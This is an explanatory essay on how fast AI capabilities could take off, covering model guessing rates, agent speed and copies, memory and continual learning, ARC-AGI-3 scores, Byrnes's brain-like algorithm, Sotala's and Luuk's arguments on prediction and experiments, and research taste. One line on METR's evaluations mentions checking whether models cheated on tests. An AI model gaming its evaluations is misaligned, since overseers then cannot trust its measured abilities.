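An error does less damage if the AI recognises that it doesn't know something, because it can then look up the answer or ask a person instead of building later steps on a mistake. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm counts how often a model that failed to answer a question correctly gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know.

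In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of these questions. In late October the figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates cover only questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so its overall error rate is lower. If two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, one that guesses on 59% of the other 40 gives about 24 wrong answers, and one that guesses on 4% gives one or two.

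More computation does not seem to be enough to stop models from guessing, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were both running at maximum effort. The large difference between leading models suggests that training matters more, and that developers could reduce guessing quickly if they made it a priority. But a model that answers "I don't know" only avoids a mistake, and the question still has to be answered.

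### Faster thinking and more copies

AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. This is partly because they write code faster, but largely because they take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go, and they have less to look up. Five times human speed is far below the thousands or millions of times that Bostrom imagined, but it still cuts a year's work to about ten weeks.

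Running an AI faster and running more copies of it help with different kinds of work. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand copies could solve them all in an hour. Debugging a complicated program is harder to divide, because each repair may reveal the next problem. If it took one AI a thousand hours, extra copies would spend most of their time waiting, but an AI that ran ten times faster would finish in a hundred.

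Most projects include both kinds of work. If 5% of a project has to happen in order and the rest divides perfectly, a hundred copies finish it about 17 times as fast as one. Ten thousand copies finish it just under 20 times as fast, because the extra 9,900 can't shorten the 5% that has to happen in order.

Copies of one model also know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be much less useful than a thousand different experts. Several copies may waste time on the same idea, which growth models include as duplicated effort. A laboratory can reduce this waste by giving each copy a different approach, but it still has to think of the approaches.

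The copies also compete with experiments for chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. When OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%.

Extra AI labour may not increase research output proportionally. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not yet shown that a 3.1-fold increase in the time its agents run leads to an equal increase in scientific results. Researchers' computing power also grew substantially over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. People had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

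Faster AI would barely speed up some work, such as METR's testing of models. Evaluating a model takes about a thousand runs, which should finish in about a day. In practice it takes at least one or two weeks, because equipment breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the model cheated. If the model ran ten times faster, METR would save less than a day.

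## Memory and learning

An AI that thinks quickly and makes few mistakes can still waste much of its work if it forgets what it learned yesterday. Working memory is the information it can use at once. Sample efficiency is how little data it needs to learn something new. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training. Developers can improve one of these without the others, so each could separately speed up or hold back a takeoff.

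### Working memory

People can hold only about four or five chunks of information in mind at once. Bostrom thinks machines could clearly do much better. In the 2014 discussion in *Superintelligence 5*, Grace was less sure. If working memory just stores information, as a sheet of paper does, people can already extend it by writing things down. If it actively combines ideas, enlarging it might take a lot of resources.

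One participant pointed out that the amount of computation depends on what a mind does with the items. If it compares every item with every other, the work grows roughly as n². If it tries every order, the work grows as n factorial (n!), which for five items is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Another participant suggested that the brain might consider every subset of the items, of which there are 2ⁿ.

| Items | Comparisons (n²) | Subsets (2ⁿ) | Orders (n!) |
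|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 32 | 120 |
| 9 | 81 | 512 | 362,880 |
| 20 | 400 | About 1 million | About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Going from five items to nine takes about three times as much work when comparing the items, but about 3,000 times as much when trying every order. A machine that tried every order and was a thousand times faster than the brain could handle only eight items in the time the brain took for five.

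The nearest equivalent in a language model is its context window, the text it can take into account while it works. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard design, an operation called attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. A million tokens need about 500 billion comparisons in each layer of the network that uses full attention, and a window ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

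Keeping a long history in a model's context window is expensive but possible. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes windows of a million tokens or more, and lists computation, memory and the difficulty of finding the right passage as the remaining limits. A million tokens is roughly what a person hears and reads in a month. Anthropic charges $8 to process a million tokens with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. At that price, an agent that reprocessed a million tokens at each of a thousand steps would cost $8,000, so developers store earlier computations and have the model summarise older text.

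The information a model keeps from one step to the next can matter more than the size of its context window. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with test software that discarded its reasoning after each move, and 38.3% with software that kept the reasoning and summarised the older parts.

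Later models show similar gaps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which the standard software let the model keep only the notes it chose to write. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for two more models.

| Model | Score with standard software | Score with reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
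| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

None of these gains required a new model, so some apparent limits on intelligence are limits on memory that developers can remove in days. But developers can make each such gain only once, and GPT-6.2 Astra cannot improve further on this test.

### Learning from few examples

Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has therefore had about 100,000 times as much language data as an adult. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager has taken in, even counting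 the 16 years before the first lesson.

Patel considers several possible explanations for this gap. Evolution is more likely to have given people a good way of learning than a large store of knowledge, because the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, while a leading model's parameters fill terabytes. Counting sights and sounds would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but blind and deaf people take in much less and are just as intelligent.

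Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps AI only needs to grow. Patel tests this with a formula from a well-known DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without increasing the error. The developer could then use about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)), which would close very little of a 100,000-fold gap.

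The formula describes current training methods, so it might not apply to a different one. For example, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with unusually big adjustments at each step.

A model that has finished this expensive training can learn some new tasks from very little. The ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet devised, try to measure that ability. The first two versions show a few examples of an unfamiliar visual rule and ask the model to apply it. ARC-AGI-3 counts how many actions the player takes, and scores each level as follows, up to a maximum of 100%:

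score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the AI takes 100 actions where the human took 10, it scores 1%. The human's action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra was taking fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard software, 81.2%. A model could get that score by completing every level with 11% more actions than the human it is compared with.

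Part of this rise may come from practice on similar games. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and in July the model scored 30.2%, almost four times the previous record. It did much worse on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below the older Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

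Patel noted in June that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, whereas AI systems still struggled after millions of hours of demonstrations. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It also did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. Hindustan Times reports that its skill extends to tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. Broad training seems to make new skills easier to learn, although the training itself is still far less efficient than human learning.

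### Learning after training

Most AI systems do not keep learning as people use them. A language model will not remember one conversation in the next unless other software stores the information, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains. Praising a chatbot's work does not change its parameters either. Many researchers consider this lack of continual learning one of the biggest obstacles to general-purpose AI, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

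Developers can't simply keep training a network, because changing it to fit new material can damage what it learned before. Brains seem to avoid this by using two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of cells, while the neocortex changes gradually.

In 2026, models mostly worked around the problem with written notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* calculates how long this could last. In its example, a model has a million-token context window, needs half of it for the task at hand, and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each task. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. This approach relies on the company releasing a new model at about that time. The notes make the AI better informed, but it becomes more intelligent only when the new model arrives.

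Better ways of storing and retrieving information can extend this limit. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the 2026 ARC Prize's paper track for a method that gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did, which the model searches by writing code.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for long-term memory storage, one of the ten abilities on their list, and expected such workarounds to fail on tasks that build on weeks of experience. Software projects are starting to test that expectation. In an Anthropic experiment, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder. Code suits this method unusually well because it is itself a record of earlier work that agents can search, while a manager who spends eight days learning how a team gets on has no such record.

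Notes may also be unsuited to some kinds of learning. A surgeon's notes are useful to another surgeon, but they would not prepare someone with no medical training to operate. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a model reading its context can probably only recombine ideas it already has, whereas changing its parameters could give it new ones.

But recombining ideas may achieve a lot. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months looking for insights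 in it.

### Sharing what one copy learns

Every copy of a model uses the same parameters. If developers found a way for models to keep learning, they could install it in all the copies at once, and a skill that one copy learned could be transferred to the others as a file. People, by contrast, have to teach one another slowly. *Superintelligence 5* lists the ability to copy minds and share memories among the advantages of digital intelligence.

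If 100,000 copies of a model each work for one day, together they gain about 270 years of experience. A model that could learn from all of it overnight would know far more about the job than any person could learn in a lifetime. Learning this way would also make up for poor sample efficiency in common tasks, since a problem that each copy meets once a day supplies 100,000 examples daily. It would help much less with rare events, such as the result of a training run that takes three months.

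Written notes cannot do this at the same scale. If each of the 100,000 copies wrote 1,000 tokens after a single task, the notes would total 100 million tokens, a hundred times what a million-token context window can hold. Continual learning that updates the model's parameters could remove that limit for all the copies at once, which makes it one of the more likely sources of a sudden gain.

Combining the lessons would still be hard. If every copy changed its own parameters, the company would have 100,000 slightly different models whose changes might not work together. It could instead collect all the copies' experience, train one model on it and distribute that model. AI companies already do something like this when they train each new model on data from earlier ones, but each round takes months. The effect on takeoff depends on how much a better method could shorten a round.

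AI companies can also afford to train inefficiently because the cost is spread over billions of sessions. Patel points out that nobody would train a human programmer who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming competent.

### Byrnes's brain-like learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to solve all this much more abruptly. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that the human cortex is roughly one general learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome. Humans then used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, that language models do not have it, and that someone will eventually find it.

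His estimates for what happens next are extreme:

- Training a human-level AI from scratch would take about a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. A single gaming graphics chip might be enough, and about ten data-centre chips could do it in a couple of weeks.
- Getting from a system that seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.
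- That step would last at most about two years, and one training run might cover all of it within a week.

This takeoff does not need AI that improves AI. A small group of human researchers would be enough, because recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation would be very low. Byrnes compares the process to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself instead of copying people. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more.

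Some evidence suggests that the right design can save a lot of computation. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the tasks in the oldest ARC test. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one chip. But its designers built it around coloured grids, and it solved only about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks. This result is therefore much weaker evidence about a system that would have to learn everything.

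Byrnes also challenges his critics to name a bottleneck that would let early versions do impressive work but keep them below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. One commenter suggests computational efficiency. The first working version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain, and researchers would take time to bring that down. The commenter expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a huge cluster to train a weaker version that automated much of AI research.

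The commenter also disputes the lesson from Go, estimating that it takes 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one. How much this would slow a takeoff depends on how many chips the new algorithm is running on when it first works. If it works on ten chips, a company with a large data centre could supply 300 times as many almost immediately, and Byrnes would be right about the speed. If the first useful version already fills the data centre, the company would need years of construction or much better algorithms. The second case, which the commenter expects, seems more likely because companies looking for a breakthrough would not restrict themselves to ten chips, though a method that nobody believes in might get no more than that.

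Byrnes thinks the algorithm is probably 5 to 25 years away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a rule of thumb that gives a similar range. If the last comparable breakthrough was t years ago, the chance of another within x years is x/(x + t). The design behind language models dates from 2017, so in 2026 the rule gives a 25% chance within three years and 50% within nine. The essay predicts that laboratories will not risk switching while their current method still works, so the new method will take over wherever language models stop improving, and progress will continue at about the same rate.

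Existing methods may also reach the same abilities first. Byrnes wrote that language models would never become superintelligent, and that they would be ordinary research tools, like a programming library, in the search for the new algorithm. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that stays unsolved for a long time even though its solution might be simple, and Claude helped to prove the hypothesis seventeen months later.

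That result makes it hard to defend the idea that language models are ordinary tools, though it does not refute his theory of the brain. A model that can prove a famous theorem may still be unable to learn a new job as a person does. If language models help to find a brain-like algorithm, they will probably have sped up other AI research before then, and the algorithm would arrive during a takeoff that had already begun.

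## Prediction and the need for experiments

Memory and learning help an AI largely because they let it predict the effects of its actions. An AI would hardly need to experiment if it could predict everything important. Otherwise, it has to run tests and wait for the results, which could slow a takeoff however quickly the AI thinks.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Kaj Sotala, *Physica Scripta*, 2017) is the most developed early attempt to judge takeoff by the components of intelligence. Sotala asked how much more capable than people AI could become, and how much time and how many resources that would take.

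### Recognition and simulation

Sotala starts from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To achieve a goal, an agent has to predict which actions will lead to it. He therefore treats intelligence as skill at learning to predict from few observations. AI research had no precise theory of how a machine would acquire this skill, so he turned to studies of how people become experts.

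These studies suggest that experts usually recognise a situation and know at once what to do, so they spend little time comparing options. Novices do compare options, and often choose badly because they don't know which details matter. The psychologist Gary Klein described a fire lieutenant who took a crew into a house with a kitchen fire. Water had little effect on the fire, and the room was strangely quiet and much too hot for a small fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He at first attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception.

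When experts face an unfamiliar situation, they have to imagine what would happen. A firefighter might work out whether a rescue harness would injure someone if it pulled on a particular part of the body. Sotala took his two components, pattern recognition and mental simulation, from this research on expertise. AI researchers have similarly divided their methods into those that find patterns in data and those that build models of the world.

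Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, and suspected that working memory sets the limit. One professor considered only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and predicted fairly accurately how Poland would change to a market economy. The forecast erred mainly because the government closed unproductive factories more cautiously than it had announced. Adding that caution as a fourth variable might have improved the next forecast considerably. Sotala thinks an AI could include far more variables, follow several lines of investigation at once and correct its model after each mistake.

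He doesn't expect an AI to gain this ability just by adding memory chips, because human working memory may depend partly on telling relevant information from irrelevant. That would require better algorithms, which an AI might find through mathematics. He suggested combining theorem provers, which can check whether steps are valid, with neural networks that pick out steps worth trying. In a similar combination, a mathematician produced the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a neural network, and software checked the steps.

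### What limits prediction

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argued that extra intelligence is of little use in an unpredictable world. Small errors in a forecast grow the further ahead it extends. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in the initial measurements then makes the forecast useful for two more days, but gaining twenty more days would require reducing that error about a thousandfold.

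Some subjects are also very hard to learn from experience. Klein and another psychologist, Daniel Kahneman, agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if there are stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert has had a lot of practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but an intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right. To use Kahneman and Klein's example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, but nobody can say how.

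Sotala accepts these limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had volunteers forecast political and economic events. The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared error in the probability of "yes" plus the squared error in the probability of "no". A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

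After the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07. A forecaster would score 0.37 by giving the correct answer a probability of 57% on every question, 0.25 by giving it 65%, and 0.07 by giving it 81%. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

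The best forecasters mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't consider far more factors than everyone else. Sotala concludes that a moderate improvement in simulation could greatly improve prediction. Working in teams also helped, by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year, and copies of an AI might share information much faster than people can.

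This is good evidence that most people could predict much better than they do, but weaker evidence of how far an AI could surpass the best people. Tetlock found that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead. An AI that tripled the superforecasters' range of 300 days would still forecast only about two and a half years ahead.

Sotala also cites a long-running study of exceptionally talented people. About 1% of the general population hold a patent. Among people in the top 1% for ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter held one, as did 19% of the top one in 10,000. Greater ability therefore seems to remain useful throughout the human range. Biological constraints such as the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs may have limited human intelligence, and there is no obvious reason why the benefits of intelligence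 should end at the same point. This is a reasonable argument that AI could become much more capable than people, but it doesn't establish how long that would take.

The limits of prediction can also change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until people learned from modern meteorology what to measure. Perhaps nobody can predict an event like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Tetlock argues that good forecasters can predict much of what follows, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action.

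For these reasons Sotala rejects the idea of a machine that plans for every possibility in advance. He compares a superhuman AI to an expert at a complicated game, who can't work out a winning strategy before the first move but beats a novice by responding better to each new position. Such an AI would only need to see a little further ahead than its opponents and change its plans more quickly.

### Whether days or weeks remain plausible

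In a preprint with the same title, Sotala (2016) stated in both the abstract and the conclusion that AI could plausibly become a major or even dominant actor within "mere days or weeks". In the manuscript he revised for the journal after comments from two anonymous reviewers, he said only that AI might develop significant abilities "in a relatively brief time" and that we can't rule this out. Progress could be very fast if going beyond human level mainly required larger simulations and more parallel lines of attention, but it would be slower if it required new ideas.

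The change seems justified. In the preprint, Sotala's case for days or weeks was mainly that he had found no way to establish a minimum time, apart from trivial physical limits. That doesn't show that the real minimum is short. Anyone who cites the paper as support for a takeoff within days is relying on a statement that he removed.

### How well AI predicted by 2026

Researchers can now measure some of what Sotala had to guess. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. In spring 2025 the professionals were ahead by about 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026 they led by only 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and another came second. The contest is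 open to both people and AI systems.

AI therefore caught up with very good human forecasters in about a year. It is harder to tell whether AI will go far beyond them. If AI forecasters are still improving quickly and happened to be level with the professionals in 2026, they should soon be well ahead. If both teams are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, they will stay level. The two close results in a row fit the second explanation slightly better, but they are only a few months apart.

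In hurricane forecasting, AI has overtaken the best earlier methods. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The meteorologist Michael Lowry found that, through early September 2026, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the official ones, and its forecasts of storms' strength were about as good.

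An extra day's warning can save many lives, but it is a modest gain in range for such a large change in method. We should expect gains this modest wherever errors grow exponentially, because each improvement of a given size adds a fixed amount of time to the range instead of multiplying it. Weather is also unusually favourable for prediction. Forecasters have decades of measurements and can check every forecast within days, which nobody can do for a war or a new technology.

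### How far thought can replace experiments

An AI that can't predict a result has to find it by experiment. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that knowledge requires interaction with the world, so even a very intelligent AI would need a long time to learn. Sotala replies that records can also provide feedback. Strong chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They predict a grandmaster's next move and then look it up. An AI could do the same with millions of recorded conversations and scientific papers, limited mainly by how fast it could find and process them.

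This works well for subjects such as mathematics and software security. Sotala accepts that physics would probably require new experiments, but suggests that an AI could become powerful enough from the easier subjects alone. Records are limited to what people have already done. Unlike a student checking the grandmaster's move, a chemist with an untested molecule has no recorded result to look up.

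Hendrik Luuk, of the drug company Pfizer, puts much more weight on experiments in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He argues that Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein but did not discover relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, detailed observations of the planets and the nineteenth-century measurements of the speed of light. A superintelligent AI would similarly start from existing human knowledge and would need new evidence to go much further.

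Archimedes lacked both the mathematics and the observations that came later. He could in principle have invented algebra and calculus by thinking, and a mind that thought a thousand times faster might have done so. But no amount of thought would have told him the result of a measurement that nobody had made. An AI is in a better position than he was, because it starts with two thousand more years of observations, and people have probably not drawn every useful conclusion from them.

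Bostrom expects a superintelligence to infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers that even ideas from pure reasoning need confirmation. Mathematics is an exception, though a theorem has no physical effect until someone builds something with it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. They kept developing the theory while they waited, however, and an AI could likewise act on a prediction that was probably right.

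### A model of choosing what to test

Luuk turns this argument into a simple model. A researcher has a list of possible ideas, and a fraction r of them would lead to progress. With probability b, the researcher identifies one of the good ideas. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and has a chance r of finding a good one. Each test therefore succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)r. The model represents intelligence only by b and assumes that every test takes the same time whoever runs it.

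If one researcher has intelligence b₁ and another has b₂, the first will make progress faster by this factor:

M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r)

The table compares a superintelligent AI that has b₁ = 0.9 with an ordinary researcher who has b₂ = 0.1.

| Share of ideas that are good (r) | AI's chance per test | Researcher's chance per test | Speedup (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
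| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 10.1% | 8.9 |

Intelligence matters more when good ideas are rare, because random choices then almost always fail. But the speedup cannot exceed a factor of 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), however hard the problem is.

Luuk also simulated research projects in which 100 potentially useful ideas are mixed with 900 worthless ones. The researcher already knows a tenth of the useful ones, tests the rest one at a time, and can reach some of them only after confirming others. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital field and 100 units in a physical one. The table gives the average time to make every discovery the researcher could reach.

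| Intelligence (b) | Digital field | Physical field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 902 |

Even a perfect chooser (b = 1) needs 902 units of time in the physical field, because it still has to run about nine tests in sequence. Raising b from 0.9 to 1 cuts the time by less than a tenth, so further intelligence can speed up the work only slightly.

The model's time unit has no fixed length, and the model's relevance to takeoff depends on that length. If a unit is one hour, a physical test takes about four days. The ordinary researcher then needs a year, and the AI with b = 0.9 needs 41 days, which is short enough for a fast takeoff. If each test takes a year, even the perfect chooser needs about nine years.

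Luuk uses two easier digital projects, in which the researcher starts with 70% of the useful ideas, to pose a dilemma for believers in a fast takeoff. When the list contains no worthless ideas, the AI is only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary researcher. With three worthless ideas for every potentially useful one, it is 7.5 times as fast. The AI's advantage is larger on the harder project only because the ordinary researcher takes so much longer, 98 units of time instead of 22, while the AI's own time hardly changes, rising from 12.2 to 13.1.

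This is a useful warning against treating a large advantage over people as proof of fast progress. It is less of a problem for a fast takeoff than it seems, because a takeoff can be fast without a large advantage. Luuk also accepts that a large advantage and fast progress can occur together in purely digital fields, where tests are quick and worthless ideas are common, and much of AI research is digital.

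### What the model leaves out

The ceiling on the speedup comes from how Luuk defines intelligence. Since b is a probability, it can't be higher than 1, so no mind can be more than ten times as fast as a researcher with b = 0.1. The value of 0.1 for ordinary researchers is an assumption, and the ceiling depends on it. In the physical simulation, the AI was 55 times as fast as a researcher with b = 0.009 and 82 times as fast as one with b = 0.0009.

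This makes the model a poor guide to how much AI could speed up science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. A century in five years would be a twentyfold speedup. The model rules this out if people have b = 0.1. But if people have b = 0.01 and only 1% of ideas are good, the formula gives an AI with b = 0.9 a speedup of 45.

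A better mind might also think of ideas that are not on the list, and one new theory could make several of the nine steps unnecessary. Luuk's written definition of intelligence allows for this, because it is based on the hypotheses a system proposes. In the simulation, though, every mind chooses from the same list, so even the best possible one can only put the items in a better order.

It might also invent faster tests. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption, and defends it by pointing out that a new method needs testing too. That is true, but a new method can save more time than it takes to develop and test. Suppose the perfect chooser first used the time of two tests, or 200 units, to develop an instrument that cut each later test from 100 units to 10. Its nine tests would then take 90 units, and the whole project 290 instead of about 900. The next project could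 use the instrument from the start. Luuk concedes that the simulation does not capture such gains.

Real experiments can also answer several questions at once, whereas each test in the simulation gives only a yes or no about one idea. Luuk replies that the perfect chooser already needs close to the minimum number of tests. But that minimum is nine only because the model requires a separate test for every discovery, and an experiment that settled three independent questions could reduce it.

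More laboratories would help in a different way. If ten of them each tested a different idea, an ordinary researcher could rule out the bad ones much faster and lose less ground to the AI. But Luuk is right that extra laboratories can't shorten a single test that everyone is waiting for, or run an experiment before the result it depends on is in. However we define intelligence, some research needs several slow tests in a row, and thinking faster doesn't make them finish sooner.

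### Waiting for a drug trial

In drug development, for example, there are perhaps 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, too many to test, and AI can help greatly by picking promising ones. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last large test before approval. The company describes the trial as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

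Better AI could do little to shorten that wait, because doctors have to see what happens to patients' lungs over time. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight to test. An AI that did the design work in a week would reduce the total from twelve years to about eight, and a later AI that did it in a minute would save only one more week.

The best way to save more time would be a faster test. For example, a blood test might predict within a month how well a patient's lungs will work a year later. But researchers would first have to follow some patients for the full year to learn whether the test was reliable. A good enough simulation of the human body might eventually replace part of a trial, though it would need similar checks.

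Many AI experiments can finish within hours or days, depending on the available computing power and how well researchers choose what to run. A software intelligence explosion could therefore make AI far better at AI research within months, while its medical discoveries were still going through drug trials, years from approval.

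## Skill at AI research

Skill at AI research is the component of intelligence that matters most for a takeoff, because it can improve the other components in the next AI. AI researchers work on speed, accuracy, memory and learning, so an AI that is good at research might, for example, design a better memory for every later model. Most other components, such as memory, only make an AI better at its own tasks.

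In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the extra research labour from a more capable AI as the first step in the feedback loop. Research skill determines how much this labour contributes to the loop.

### Four parts of the work

AI research has at least four parts: having new ideas, choosing experiments, writing and running code, and interpreting results. Suppose a team wants to train a model to the same standard with half as much text. They need an idea for how to do it, such as removing repetitive web pages, and an experiment that would test the idea without using all their chips. Then they have to write the code and keep it running when a machine fails. Finally, they have to decide whether a 0.5% improvement is real or just luck.

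Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it, distinguishes the tactical skill of designing and analysing experiments from the strategic skill of deciding what to work on.

Good taste in choosing experiments has much the same effect as owning more chips. If one in fifty of a mediocre researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, and one in ten of a good researcher's does, the good researcher gets five times as many improvements from the same hardware. Faster coding can't increase the number of improvements this way once the chips are always in use.

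### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, separates coding from taste in its forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and its later updates predict when AI will reach a series of milestones:

- An Automated Coder can do all of an AI company's coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
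- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An Automated Coder still needs better research taste to become a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the model, a company's research effort is its average taste multiplied by the rate at which it can run experiments. AI's taste improves as developers use more computing power and better algorithms, and AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own.

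The company's average taste therefore rises slowly at first. If an AI has better taste than only ten of 100 researchers, replacing those ten barely changes the average. Once it has better taste than 90, it makes most of the decisions, and any further improvement in the AI improves most of the company's research.

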